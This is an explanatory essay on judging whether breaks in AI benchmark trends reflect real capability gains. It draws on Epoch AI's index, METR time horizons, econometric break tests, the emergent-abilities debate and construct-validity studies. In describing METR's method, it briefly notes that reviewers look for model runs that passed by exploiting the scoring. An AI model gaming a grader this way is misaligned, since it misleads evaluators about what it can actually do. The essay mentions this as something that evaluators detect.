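# Agreement across independent measures as a test of whether AI capability has really changed

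## From a jump in scores to a change in the models

Researchers track the progress of AI models mainly by comparing their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks that a computer can check. Newer models tend to score higher than older ones, and the rise is often steady enough that people extend the trend to predict future scores. Sometimes the next scores are well above the trend. Either the models have changed or something about the test has produced the jump, and the scores on that test alone are rarely enough to tell which. A common way to decide is to look at other tests of the same ability.

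A construct is the ability that a test's builders want to capture, such as skill at mathematics. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the textbook *AI Measurement Science* treats measurement as an inference that needs justification like any other. A measure is any procedure that yields a number for a construct. Examples include a benchmark, an index that combines forty benchmarks, and a record of real work, such as the share of AI-written code that a company accepts.

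A trend break is a point where scores over time leave their earlier line. In a level shift, scores jump once and then keep rising at the old pace. In a slope change, the pace changes, and an acceleration is a slope change that increases the pace.

### Three mathematics tests

In an invented case, three groups working separately have each built a mathematics test, one of contest problems, one of university exam questions and one of word problems. Four models come out half a year apart, each scoring four points higher than the one before on every test, and then a fifth comes out.

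| Test | Models 1 to 4 | Model 5, if one test jumps | Model 5, if all three jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | 30, 34, 38, 42 | 62 | 62 |
| Exam questions | 40, 44, 48, 52 | 56 | 71 |
| Word problems | 45, 49, 53, 57 | 61 | 75 |

Most people would conclude from the last column that the model has become much better at mathematics. In the column before it, where only the contest test shows a break, most would suspect the test, perhaps because its problems had leaked onto the internet and into the training data.

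That pair of reactions is the inference at issue, and it contains two claims. The agreement claim is that a break reflects a change in the models if it appears on several independently built measures of the same construct. The lone-break claim is that a break on only one benchmark comes from the benchmark itself. People usually state these as a single rule, but neither follows from the other. The agreement claim means that *only* a real change in ability moves all the measures together, while the lone-break claim requires that a real change in ability *always* moves all of them.

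The agreement claim and the lone-break claim can each fail while the other holds. Suppose that in the same month, all three groups start letting models write ten times as much working before they answer. Scores jump on every test, but they would have jumped for the old models too, so the agreement claim wrongly implies that the models have improved. This is a shared fault, a cause that moves several measures at once without any change in the construct. Now suppose instead that models already score 97% on the exam questions and the word problems. These tests are saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that further gains cannot appear. The fifth model really is much better, but only the contest test can show it, so the lone-break claim wrongly implies that the models have not improved.

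Even if the other tests rule out a change in the ability, a break in one test alone doesn't show that the benchmark is bad, because several other things could explain the odd result. Checking one test against others is much older than AI testing, and the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made it systematic in 1959 with their multitrait-multimethod approach.

### The item response model

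Comparing breaks across tests runs into a problem of units, since twenty points on one test may be far harder to gain than twenty points on another. Educational testers met the same problem with students who had sat different exams. Their answer was the item response model, a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the pattern of scores. In the form that matters here:

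score = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals one half at x = 0, so a test-taker whose ability matches the difficulty scores 50%. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a worked example on a scale where strong models of 2025 sit near 150. Two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract grid puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4. Their discriminations, which set how steeply scores rise with ability, are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model of ability 150, the expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model of ability 140 should get 39% and about 25%. The same ten-point gain in ability therefore raises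 the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, and someone who looked only at the raw scores might take the ARC-AGI gain for a break in the trend and the WeirdML gain for ordinary progress.

The curve is flat at both ends, where a change in ability barely changes the score. In scores that Epoch AI published, GPT-4 of March 2023 had 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest. In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 6% on the contest and 0% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. A month later o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers), scored 47% on the contest and 1% on FrontierMath at its high setting. The large gain on the contest barely showed on FrontierMath because FrontierMath was still too hard.

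### How Epoch AI and METR build their measures

Two measures dominate arguments about the pace of AI progress, and both rest on this S-shaped curve. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They applied the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model needs to have taken all of them, because models that took several link the benchmarks together. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit assigns the second a higher difficulty, so a new model that took only the second can still be placed on the common scale.

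Epoch AI now estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together using Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. The zero point and unit size of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. The fit does not use release dates, so an upward bend in the ECI over time would not be the result of a built-in assumption about time.

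Ho and colleagues acknowledge that treating capability as one number is a limitation of the ECI, since models plainly have different strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. The method also uses average scores, so arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. The forty-one benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence than forty-one independent ones would.

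METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled people on each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where no reliable times exist, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The AI model then tries every task six times inside a scaffold (software that gives it tools and manages the interaction), and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring. The roughly 230 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

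To turn passes into a horizon, METR (2026) fits one curve per model:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

With a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of two hours, the model's chance of success is σ(log 4), or 80%, on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. Both horizons describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work on its own.

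METR's model has the same form as the item response model, with one large difference. The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty beforehand from the time humans take to do it. That makes the result easy to interpret, but it assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, models whose ability grew at a constant rate would have moved quickly through this range, and the plot of their time horizons would show a break there even though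 the growth in ability had not changed.

Whether a model appears to be above the trend can also depend on the success rate used. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, though well within the margin of error, and on the trend or just below it at 80%. METR also warns that its current figures above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has so few tasks of that length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026.

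### Five explanations of a break

When scores on any of these measures depart from their trend line, the models may have gained the ability. This is the explanation people usually care about, but four others are possible.

The models may have changed in some other way that raises scores. Epoch AI notes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. This can be hard to distinguish from a real gain. METR has published about 15% of its tasks and kept the rest private. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of almost twelve hours on all tasks and just over seven on the private ones, a gap that looks like the result of training on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR's analyst found the high scores legitimate and noted that nearly all of the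 gap came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks, a type of work at which this model is strong anyway. The analyst attributed the gap to how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The benchmark may also be flawed. Wrong answer keys can hold the best possible score below 100%. The analysis can be at fault too. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that slightly flattened every curve. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend steeper. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, though the models themselves hadn't changed.

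The testing conditions may have changed while the tasks stayed the same. Ho and colleagues note that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of computation a model may use to answer. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its evaluations to new software and enlarged its task suite at the same time. It re-estimated 14 models, and the new figures generally lay within the old margins of error. This is reassuring about individual models but does not settle how fast the figures are growing. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth after the update at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and attributed the faster growth to the models, although the tasks had also changed.

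The remaining alternative explanation is chance, which is more plausible than it sounds. Ho and colleagues simulated years of scores in which progress never sped up, then ran a procedure that fits a line with one bend and reports an acceleration if the later part is steep enough. It wrongly reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, the procedure puts a break in April 2024. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

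### What depends on the answer

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the pace of progress has changed, because growth compounds. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers the case where the jump to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 marked a lasting new pace, with horizons doubling every month. An 87-hour horizon would then reach 11,136 hours in seven months, which is over five years of full-time work. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach 174 hours. The essay describes the monthly pace as unlikely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a milder case of this problem. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra was unsure whether the trend had sped up, and raised the forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus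 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Safety policies also depend on knowing whether capability has really changed, since developers want to notice if AI systems begin to speed up the development of better ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal under which each company would commit not to pass certain measured limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such limits are useful only if the measurements are reliable. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially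 before becoming fully automatic. METR later had much closer access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

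## What counts as the same break on two measures

The agreement claim and the lone-break claim both assume that people can tell whether two measures show the same break. This was easy with the invented mathematics tests because the fifth model's jump was much larger than the earlier gains. It is harder with real scores, which are fewer and noisier. Different tests also often cover different models, and each test has its own units.

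### Finding a break in one series

Suppose an analyst has plotted scores against release dates and suspects an acceleration. The usual check begins with one straight line through all the points, the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the scores. The analyst then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint, tries many possible dates for the breakpoint, and keeps the best one:

score = a + b × time + c × max(0, time − breakpoint)

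This formula describes a slope change, because the last term is zero before the breakpoint and the slope changes from b to b + c after it. For a level shift, the last term is c from the breakpoint onwards. *Unit root tests with multiple breaks* (Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron, 2006) calls a slope change "changing growth" and a level shift a "crash", and adds a mixed kind in which both happen together.

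Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is the special case where c = 0. The analyst therefore needs a penalty for the extra freedom. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for n scores and p fitted parameters is, up to a constant:

BIC = n × ln(sum of squares / n) + p × ln(n)

The preferred model is the one with the lower BIC. Two joined lines have two more parameters than one line, c and the breakpoint, so their BIC is lower only if their sum of squares is less than n^(−2/n) times that of the single line. This requires a reduction of about 9% with 100 scores and about 28% with 17, the number of record-setting models in Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI.

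This requirement is weaker than it looks for a short series, because the search over dates gives the two lines many chances to fit noise. According to a summary by EViews, a maker of statistical software, Chow tested for a break at a date known beforehand in 1960. That same year, Quandt proposed trying every date and taking the largest test statistic, but Andrews only worked out how large that statistic tends to get by chance in 1993. The BIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which tends to understate how much freedom the search gives. The procedure that raised so many false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations searched in the same way.

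A series in which shocks have permanent effects, called a unit-root series, can also produce false breaks. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish such series from broken trends as one of the three main advances of the previous fifteen years. The scores of leading AI models could plausibly behave like unit-root series, because developers build each model on what they learned from the last, so one lucky discovery raises the scores of all later models. The scores then wander away from any straight line, and an analyst who fits two lines will often find a "break" even though the underlying pace never changed.

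### Sparse points and crowded releases

Random error can also hide a real break. Suppose true progress speeds up from 8 to 12 points a year, each score has a random error of about 3 points, and developers release one leading model a quarter. After a year, the new slope estimated from the five scores since the break has a standard error of about 3.8 points a year, nearly as large as the 4-point change. After two years, with nine scores, the standard error falls to about 1.5. A 50% acceleration could therefore go undetected for more than a year.

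Ten versions of a model released a month apart provide far less information than ten unrelated models would, because they usually share most of their training. Frequent releases can also create an apparent acceleration. Analysts usually plot the best score so far, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If several models are equally able, the best score of two exceeds their true level by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error, and the best of ten exceeds it by 1.54. Going from two releases a quarter to ten would therefore raise the best score by about 3 points in the example, even if no model had improved.

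Release timing can also produce a shared break. If a company holds back a strong model for six months and then releases it, every measure stays flat and then jumps. The jump reflects a real difference between models, but it doesn't show how fast the company's research advanced.

### The conditions for a match

For two measures to show the same break, the same models have to produce it, and often they don't. In the data that Epoch AI published with its analysis, the top model on the ECI at the end of 2025 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no time horizon. The longest time horizon belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was seventh on the ECI. Even where the model is the same, the settings may differ. OpenAI's o3, for example, has an ECI score at its high reasoning setting and a time horizon at medium. Record lines through different models can bend at different places even if both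 measures are perfect. Analysts can restrict the comparison to models that both tests covered at the same settings, but this discards data they can hardly spare.

The dates of the two breaks have to be compatible, and each fitted date has a margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI breakpoint is 17 months wide. Intervals that wide overlap easily, so an overlap is weak evidence of a shared date.

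The break must also be in the same direction and of the same kind on both measures. A level shift and a slope change can't be told apart with only one model after the break. In the invented contest test, scores rose from 42 to 62. A score of 66 for the next model would mean a level shift, with progress back to its old pace of four points a model, while a score of 82 would mean the pace had changed.

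Finally, the sizes of the breaks have to be comparable. Raw points are not comparable across tests, so analysts tend to divide the slope after the break by the slope before it. This ratio has no units, so a doubling on one test looks the same as a doubling on another. Whether the two doublings are equivalent depends on the tests' scales, which are the hardest part of the comparison.

### Tests for a common date

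In economics, *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) derives a confidence interval for the date of a single break shared by several series. Adding series narrows the interval, provided that they break on the same date. Adding more years of data does not, because observations far from the break provide almost no information about its date. The paper applies the method to output growth in three European countries and to American consumption, investment and output. Estima's replication of the European example, *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, places the break one period away from the published date because the original calculations contained a programming error.

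The extra precision of Bai and colleagues' method depends on assuming that all the series break on the same date, which the method then estimates. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) extends the method to large numbers of series under the same assumption, which is reasonable for something like a debt crisis that hits every company's shares. The dispute over AI benchmarks is about whether they share a break date, so a method that assumes they do cannot be used to test this.

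Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, pointed out that nobody had offered a test of the assumption that the series break on the same date, and built one. They fit the model twice, first requiring every series to break on the same date, then letting each break on its own date. If the second fit is much better, they reject the common date. Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, adapted the test to trend lines that join at the breakpoint, the kind people fit to AI scores.

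Kim and colleagues checked their test for a common break date on simulated pairs of series with 100 observations each, both breaking at the midpoint. The test should have wrongly rejected the common date in 5% of cases, but the simplest version did so in up to 50% when the noise in one period carried over into the next. A bootstrap, which generates many artificial data sets with a common break and compares the real result with theirs, reduced the rate to about 5%.

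Kim and colleagues then compared global temperatures with radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. Forcing broke in 1963 or 1966. The estimated dates for the raw temperatures were widely scattered, but the bootstrapped test did not reject a common date for any pair. They attributed this to noise, since temperatures vary so much from year to year that their break could have fallen almost anywhere. They got more precise dates only after removing the effect of two natural Atlantic climate cycles, and they concluded that temperatures and forcing shared a break.

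When the series are noisy, failing to reject a common date is therefore weak evidence for one. AI researchers with about 17 record scores per measure, far fewer than the 100 observations in the simulations, would probably fail to reject most of the time. The test also assumes that every series breaks and that the analyst knows how many times, so it can't be used to find out whether a second benchmark broke at all. Kim and colleagues provide a separate test for that, which uses a clear break in one series to help detect a fainter one in another, but it required too much computation for them to check its reliability by simulation.

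### When the scale makes the kink

All these methods treat the gaps between scores as meaningful. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit. A benchmark score is an exact count of correct answers, but as evidence of ability it is closer to an ordinal scale. A model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 50%, which is probably better than one that scores 40%, but the two gaps in ability may not be equal.

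In a hypothetical task with ten steps, such as a long calculation, a model must get every step right, and errors at different steps are independent. Per-step accuracy rises by ten percentage points from each of five successive models to the next. A model's chance of getting the whole task right is its per-step accuracy to the tenth power.

| Model | Per-step accuracy | Success rate on the whole task | Logarithm (base 10) of the success rate |
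|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | −3.01 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.006 | −2.22 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.028 | −1.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.107 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.349 | −0.46 |

The three columns show the same models in the same order. Per-step accuracy rises at a constant rate. Success rate accelerates, with gains of half a point, two points, eight points and then 24, and a fit of two joined lines puts a break between the third and fourth models. The logarithm of the success rate rises by less with each model.

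Which column is the better guide depends on what one wants to know. Someone who needs finished calculations gets almost nothing from the first three models and a good deal from the fifth, so for that person the acceleration is real. The steady per-step column is better for judging whether the developers' methods have suddenly improved. The same choice arises with time horizons. If they double from 10 minutes to 20, 40 and 80 at equal intervals, progress is steady on a logarithmic axis and accelerating in minutes.

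If a series of scores keeps rising, one increasing change of scale will turn it into a straight line, and another will put a bend at any chosen point. A smooth change of scale can bend a line or straighten a curve, but it cannot create or remove a sharp corner. However, a couple of dozen points are too few to tell a corner from a curve, and a two-line fit will show a break either way. Epoch AI, for example, did not compare its two-line fit with smooth exponential growth. A scale can also have a corner of its own, for instance where a test suite's easy tasks run out and a harder set begins.

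The item response model puts benchmarks on a common unit by assuming that scores on all of them follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. If the real curves have other shapes, the gaps between AI models change, but their order mostly stays the same. Whether the ECI shows an acceleration therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of those curves.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

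In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which small language models lack and which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Researchers have argued at length about whether the models' abilities really jump or whether the scale used to score them only makes it seem so. That dispute is about changes with model size instead of time, but the question is the same.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. They assumed that the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the expected score is roughly that chance raised to the power L. The ten-step table shows the effect.

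"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four models in the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. Rescoring the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, made the curve smooth. With more test questions, small models that had appeared to score zero turned out to do better than chance.

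"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sudden jumps, and over 92% of the hand-annotated emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which grade answers as all or nothing. For LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were available, the jumps vanished when the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, replaced all-or-nothing grading of multiple-choice questions. The paper also produced jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only for several correct classifications in a row.

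Rescoring the same answers makes the evidence strong, because any difference between the two curves must come from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues said that some earlier claims of emergent abilities looked like artefacts of the analysis, but they explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in early 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

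Later research found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams, using copies saved during training. Accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score all changed abruptly once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain value. All-or-nothing grading therefore cannot fully explain the jumps on those two tests, although the paper used only three of the possible metrics.

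*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. Their emergence score, which they took from earlier work, divides the total gain by the median step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gain 85 points with a median step of 10, which gives a score of 8.5. That was below their threshold, though most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks where jumps persist under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) further objects that a metric has a meaning as well as a mathematical form. For example, edit distance gives a model partial credit for getting four of a sum's five digits right, even though the answer is wrong.

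*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous quantities, including word length and changes in vocabulary, and found that they shifted abruptly together. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that the model had really reorganised itself and that the shift was not an artefact of measurement. Their case is stronger than a similar one based on model releases would be. If a closely tracked quantity truly jumps, it still jumps under any continuous change of scale. Model releases always have gaps between them, and no sharp line separates a large gap from a jump.

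*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the dispute has produced a practical rule for judging claims of emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, advises checking the choice of metric first, and treats a claim as stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of tasks.

### What survives a change of scale

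Any increasing change to a test's scale preserves every rise, tie and decline in scores from one model to another. If record scores stayed flat for a year and then began to rise, the rise would show up on every such scale, though saturation or coarse scoring could have caused the flat period.

Two tests can rank every model identically and still differ in the size of a break and in the ratio of the slopes before and after it. With as few data points as AI researchers have, they can also differ in whether the break looks like a level shift or a slope change, and in the date at which a fitted line bends. Acceleration therefore depends on more than the order of the scores, so one test can show progress speeding up while the other does not, even if both are sound.

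Disagreements about order are different, because rescaling a measure cannot change how it ranks models. Epoch AI's data contain a small example. o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, is slightly ahead of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI (135.2 against 134.1) but behind it on time horizons (22 minutes against 30). Either the two measures capture different things or chance has reversed the pair, and here the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain it. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if a whole group of models, such as the reasoning models, moved ahead of its contemporaries on one measure and stayed level with them on another. The firmest evidence that two measures show the same break is therefore that the same models have overtaken the same rivals on both.

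## When two benchmarks measure the same capability

Scores on two benchmarks can depart from their trends on the same date, in the same models, even when the benchmarks measure different things. Their agreement is evidence that a particular capability has changed only if both measure that capability. A shared label such as "reasoning" is weak evidence that they do, because whoever builds a benchmark also chooses what to call it. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and they usually address it by checking which tests agree with which others, and how strongly.

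### A grid of traits and methods

A test score depends partly on what is being measured and partly on how the test measures it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treated every test as a pairing of a trait (the characteristic of interest) with a method, such as a questionnaire, ratings by classmates or multiple choice. Two multiple-choice tests may agree because they measure the same trait or only because some people are better at multiple choice, and a single pair of tests can't show which. To separate these explanations, they proposed measuring several traits by each of several methods and comparing all the correlations.

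In an invented example, thirty AI models take one multiple-choice test and one written test in each of two subjects, mathematics and medicine. Another AI model grades the written answers. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that they rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| | Maths, multiple choice | Medicine, multiple choice | Maths, written | Medicine, written |
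|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.90 | | | |
| Medicine, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.90 | | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | |
| Medicine, written | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The diagonal shows each test's reliability, meaning how well it agrees with a repeat of itself. The two mathematics tests agree at 0.70 and the two medicine tests at 0.65. This is convergent evidence, meaning agreement between different methods of measuring one trait. Tests that share neither subject nor format agree at 0.30 in both cases. Tests that share only a format agree at 0.45 and 0.50. The excess over 0.30, which is 0.15 and 0.20, is a rough estimate of the method effect, the agreement that comes from format alone.

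Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, the correlations between different measures of the same trait should be well above zero. Second, they should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should exceed the correlations between tests that share only a method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check. The last three requirements provide discriminant evidence, which shows that a test doesn't simply measure something else. The invented tests meet the first three.

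Now suppose that every correlation between different tests were 0.80. The two mathematics tests would agree better than before, but they would agree just as well with the medicine tests, so their agreement would not show that they measured mathematics in particular. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other things. Their classic case was a 1930s test of "social intelligence" whose subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they correlated with parts of a test of mental alertness. They also found that the method of measurement strongly affected correlations in older data. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

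### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

AI benchmarks don't fit neatly into such a grid, because their builders rarely vary subject and format systematically. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the method to the benchmarks that exist. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labeled each benchmark by what its builders said it measured. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. For example, school word problems and law-school admission questions both counted as reasoning, and medical exam questions counted as knowledge.

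They excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four were saturated, which they defined as the best model leading the median model by less than 5% of the score range. On the other four, their ranking of three models disagreed with the ranking in HELM, an older large-scale evaluation. Those four mostly measured whether a model followed the answer format. The prompt for one of them, bAbI, told models to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. Three models are weak evidence for excluding a benchmark, but the outputs supported the decision.

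Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, two with the same capability label agreed no better than two with different labels. With summarization left out, the difference between the average correlations of these two kinds of pairs was zero to two decimal places. A reasoning benchmark ranked the models in about the same order as a knowledge benchmark did, as in the version of the invented grid where every correlation is 0.80.

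Desai and colleagues tested whether pairs of benchmarks measure the same ability, using answers to individual questions and the simplest item response model, which has no discrimination term. For each pair, they fitted one ability per AI model, then two, one for each benchmark, and compared how well each version predicted held-out answers. The prediction score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions. Using two abilities raised it by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

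The method can detect a difference when there is one. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalize it for declining harmless ones. Model rankings on the two kinds of benchmark correlated at −0.42, and using separate abilities for them improved the predictions by 0.062. The main pattern also held when Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later.

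Two features of the study limit how far the capability result extends. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and in such a group the large models beat the small ones on nearly everything, which raises all the correlations. A study of the twenty strongest models might find sharper differences between subjects. The study also limited most multiple-choice answers to five tokens at first, which left many models no room to work through a problem. Reasoning might look more distinct from knowledge if models could write out long intermediate steps.

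### Shared format and the case of BBQ

Desai and colleagues also asked whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. They used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, since each of these groups contained more than one format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers graded by an AI judge. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a format and whether they shared a label. The coefficient for a shared format was 0.275, against 0.138 for a shared label. When they reduced the formats to two, AI-judged and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label disappeared.

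This result is only weak evidence about mathematics or coding tests. The AI-judged benchmarks in that group were refusal tests, and nearly all the refusal tests used an AI judge, so format and subject largely coincided. The only test that clearly distinguished format from subject was a multiple-choice refusal test, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. Multiple-choice and exact-match tests, the usual formats for capability benchmarks, did not separate clearly from each other. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI judge can make tests agree, but it gives little reason to think that two multiple-choice mathematics tests agree mainly because of their format.

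Its bias benchmarks give clearer evidence of a method effect. Several of them measure both gender bias and racial bias. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between gender scores from different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias were two stable traits, a model's gender scores should match across benchmarks.

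One bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. If a new generation of models reasoned much better, BBQ accuracy would probably jump too, and anyone who relied on the benchmarks' labels would mistake the better reasoning for a separate reduction in bias.

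### What would justify talk of separate capabilities

If all benchmarks agree with one another, it is hard to justify speaking of separate capabilities. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that scores on MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks, should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz. Otherwise the two tests are evidence only of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

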